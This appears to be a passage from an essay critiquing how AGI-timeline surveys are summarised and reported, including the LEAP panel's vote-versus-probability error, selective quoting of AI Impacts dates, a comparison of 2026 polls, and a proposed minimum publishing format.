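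Each person named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033 and the mean was 2034, with quartiles of 2031 and 2036 and a range of 2027 to 2045. All 59 people gave a year, so these figures don't depend on how "never" is coded. In an optional question, 48 of them also named the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

In the comments, one reader argued that the survey understated the variance in timelines, citing two forecasters from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Another commenter replied that each range describes one person's beliefs, while the survey reports many people's medians.

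The reply was correct, because individual uncertainty of 168 years is compatible with any amount of disagreement. As another example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work. That median would fall between the safety leaders' quartiles, but the post's quartiles are 18 years apart, while the leaders' are five years apart. If all 59 leaders had held this view, the survey would have shown no disagreement.

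The first reader accepted the correction and made a fairer comparison, between the leaders' median dates and those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In that survey, half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. Someone else suggested that the difference came from the definition, since AI Impacts asked about "all" tasks or occupations and the summit's organisers asked about 90% of roles. The first reader thought the difference came mostly from who took part. We can't tell from the two surveys which explanation is right, because they differed in both definition and population. Merging the answers about tasks and occupations also widened the AI Impacts range.

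Selection probably explains at least part of the narrow spread. Other commenters pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to work on AI safety, and that the organisers had invited a group with similar views. One estimated that this group represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. A bootstrap band would not show this selection effect, because it measures only how the result would vary among people selected in the same way.

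In the survey, 73% of respondents also gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035. A careless writer could misreport this as a 73% chance of AGI by 2035. If every respondent had answered exactly 50%, the share giving at least a 50% chance would have been 100%, but the average probability would have been only 50%.

### A panel's votes reported as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with the LEAP question about "rapid" progress, when it reported forecasts of the panel's votes as probabilities. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid as the best match and 28% to choose slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's 2025 report on LEAP, and *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, both contain the error.

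A forecast of votes combines uncertainty about the world with expected disagreement among the voters. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid, and expects 80% of the panel to call it rapid if it is and 10% to call it rapid if it isn't. That panelist should forecast 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 24% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would give the same forecast.

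Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), comparing it to an election forecast. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning.

An author of the LEAP report replied that the researchers can check forecasts of a future vote against its outcome and reward the accurate ones. They can't check a panelist's private opinion of how fast AI is progressing in this way. The author at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, but agreed to restore the words "best matching", which the report had dropped. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question too. The institute had corrected both texts by early December 2025.

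Bouchard originally complained about the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected much less progress had no scenario that matched their view, like people who are asked for a date and can't answer "never".

The report's author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed little sign of a problem, since panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%. Bouchard objected that a high figure could have been used to make the same argument, and that only a second version of the question could show whether the wording had influenced the answers.

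Bouchard is right about the need for a second version. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The report's author thought this difference came more from difficulty with very small probabilities than from a general effect of wording, and said LEAP was running its own framing tests. It is less clear that the slow scenario was too ambitious. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three hours.

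### How one date travels

When a survey produces two dates, other writers often repeat only one. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only 2047, the date for tasks, and one gave both 2047 and 2116, the date for occupations. Seven articles are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern fits the press coverage. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* includes both questions in its text but only tasks in its headline.

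The choice of which prediction to report can affect what readers conclude. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* said experts think human-level AI is likely to arrive in readers' lifetimes, and originally gave only 2047 from the 2023 survey. One reader objected that most people alive today will probably not live until 2116, the survey's date for occupations. The writers agreed to add that date and Adamczewski's combined estimate. They still thought 2047 was closer to a date for human-level AI, assuming that people gave later dates for occupations because of obstacles other than AI's ability. They also kept the claim about lifetimes. Under Adamczewski's combined estimate, which gives a 50% chance by 2073, that claim depends on the reader's age, since someone who was 30 in 2025 would be 78 by then.

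Adamczewski merges the two questions partly to prevent this kind of selection. He thinks people will repeat a single number no matter what the researchers do, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they like. A merged date removes that choice, but it also hides the gap of about 70 years, which is one of the most important findings about the survey's reliability.

His suggested wording can confuse readers too. A reader of the AISafety.info article called the full version "completely inscrutable" and had to look up what "the middle half" of experts meant. Adamczewski explains in brackets that a quarter of experts gave less than 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. This explanation is clearer and could replace the term.

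In his shortest version, he says that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is better than giving a single year, but it leaves out the disagreement among experts. The two dates are the 20% and 80% points of a median curve, but a reader could easily mistake them for the range that contains most experts' dates.

### The headline dates in 2026

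The table compares five recent results. Playtech reports the Cybernews poll as percentages for each range of years, so the date given for that poll is the range that contains the median.

| Poll | Date | Event | Who answered | Statistic | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 AI researchers | Year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% | Entered as 100,000,000 years in 2023; Portfolio gives no rule for 2024 |
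| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 2050 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | AI experts on the panel | Median year, if it happens before 2100 | Left out of the date, with a separate median chance of 80% that it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, August 2026 | 2033 | First general AI system | Anyone who joins the site | Median of a pool that favours recent forecasts | Shares the probability beyond the last date, if the scale is open |
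| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 2033 | AI can automate more than 90% of roles | 59 AI safety leaders | Median of the years given for a 50% chance | Nobody's answer; all 59 gave a year |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 2029–2031 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 AI researchers | Median range | Ranked last; chosen by 3.9% |

These five dates don't all measure the same thing. LEAP's date would be about 2057 if the missing 20% were counted as later, and the AI Impacts date would be 2098 if it were for occupations instead of tasks.

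The polls also differ in age. The AI Impacts answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of recipients responded. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that the researchers used to compile their list.

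The Cybernews median depends on how many people said "don't know". Of the 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years, for a total of 46.6%. Another 19.4% chose three to five years, so the median falls in that range if everyone else expected a longer wait or said "never". But if about 7% or more of the 103 said "don't know" and the analyst dropped them, the median would move to "within two years".

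The 17-year gap between LEAP's experts and the safety leaders is hard to attribute to physical work, because the leaders gave earlier dates even though their definition of AGI includes physical work and LEAP's excludes it. Several leaders said their dates would have been earlier still for computer-based jobs alone. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. It requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional and most of the panel to agree that it does. Selection may explain much of the rest.

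A forecast given as a calendar date can also appear to move when the expected wait hasn't changed. According to AISafety.info, the Metaculus date for the first general AI system was 2031 as of June 2024. By August 2026 it was 2033, so forecasters as a group expected a seven-year wait both times.

### What to publish

The headline should state a typical answer, the spread around it and the number of people who gave no date. For the ten-person poll, a suitable sentence would be:

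"Nine of the ten people gave a view. Their median predicted wait was 6 years, but three expected at most 4 years and three said '10 or more' or 'never'."

The only technical term it uses is "median", and readers can't mistake it for a statement about how unsure each person is. The table shows the minimum that the pollster should publish with it.

| Item | Ten-person poll |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "How many years remain until the event?", with every answer option and instruction |
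| People polled | 10 |
| Plain numbers | 6 (60%) |
| "Already" | 0 (0%) |
| "10 or more" | 2 (20%) |
| "Never" | 1 (10%) |
| "Don't know" | 1 (10%) |
| Weights | Equal |
| Quartiles of the nine views, with "never" last | 4 years, 6 years, "10 or more" |
| Median if the "don't know" comes first or last | 5.5 or 7 years |
| Mean of the plain numbers only | 4.7 years |
| Mean with "10 or more" and "never" both coded as 10 | 6.4 years |
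| Mean with "10 or more" coded as 10 and "never" as 100 | 16.4 years |

The last three rows let readers see for themselves why the headline uses the median.

A pollster who collects probabilities should add the combined forecast for at least two years, the quartiles of people's answers for each of those years, and the typical width of one person's range. If the same people answer again later, the pollster should also report how many moved in each direction. LEAP did this when it asked again how much AI will change society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels. Most participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, but 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.
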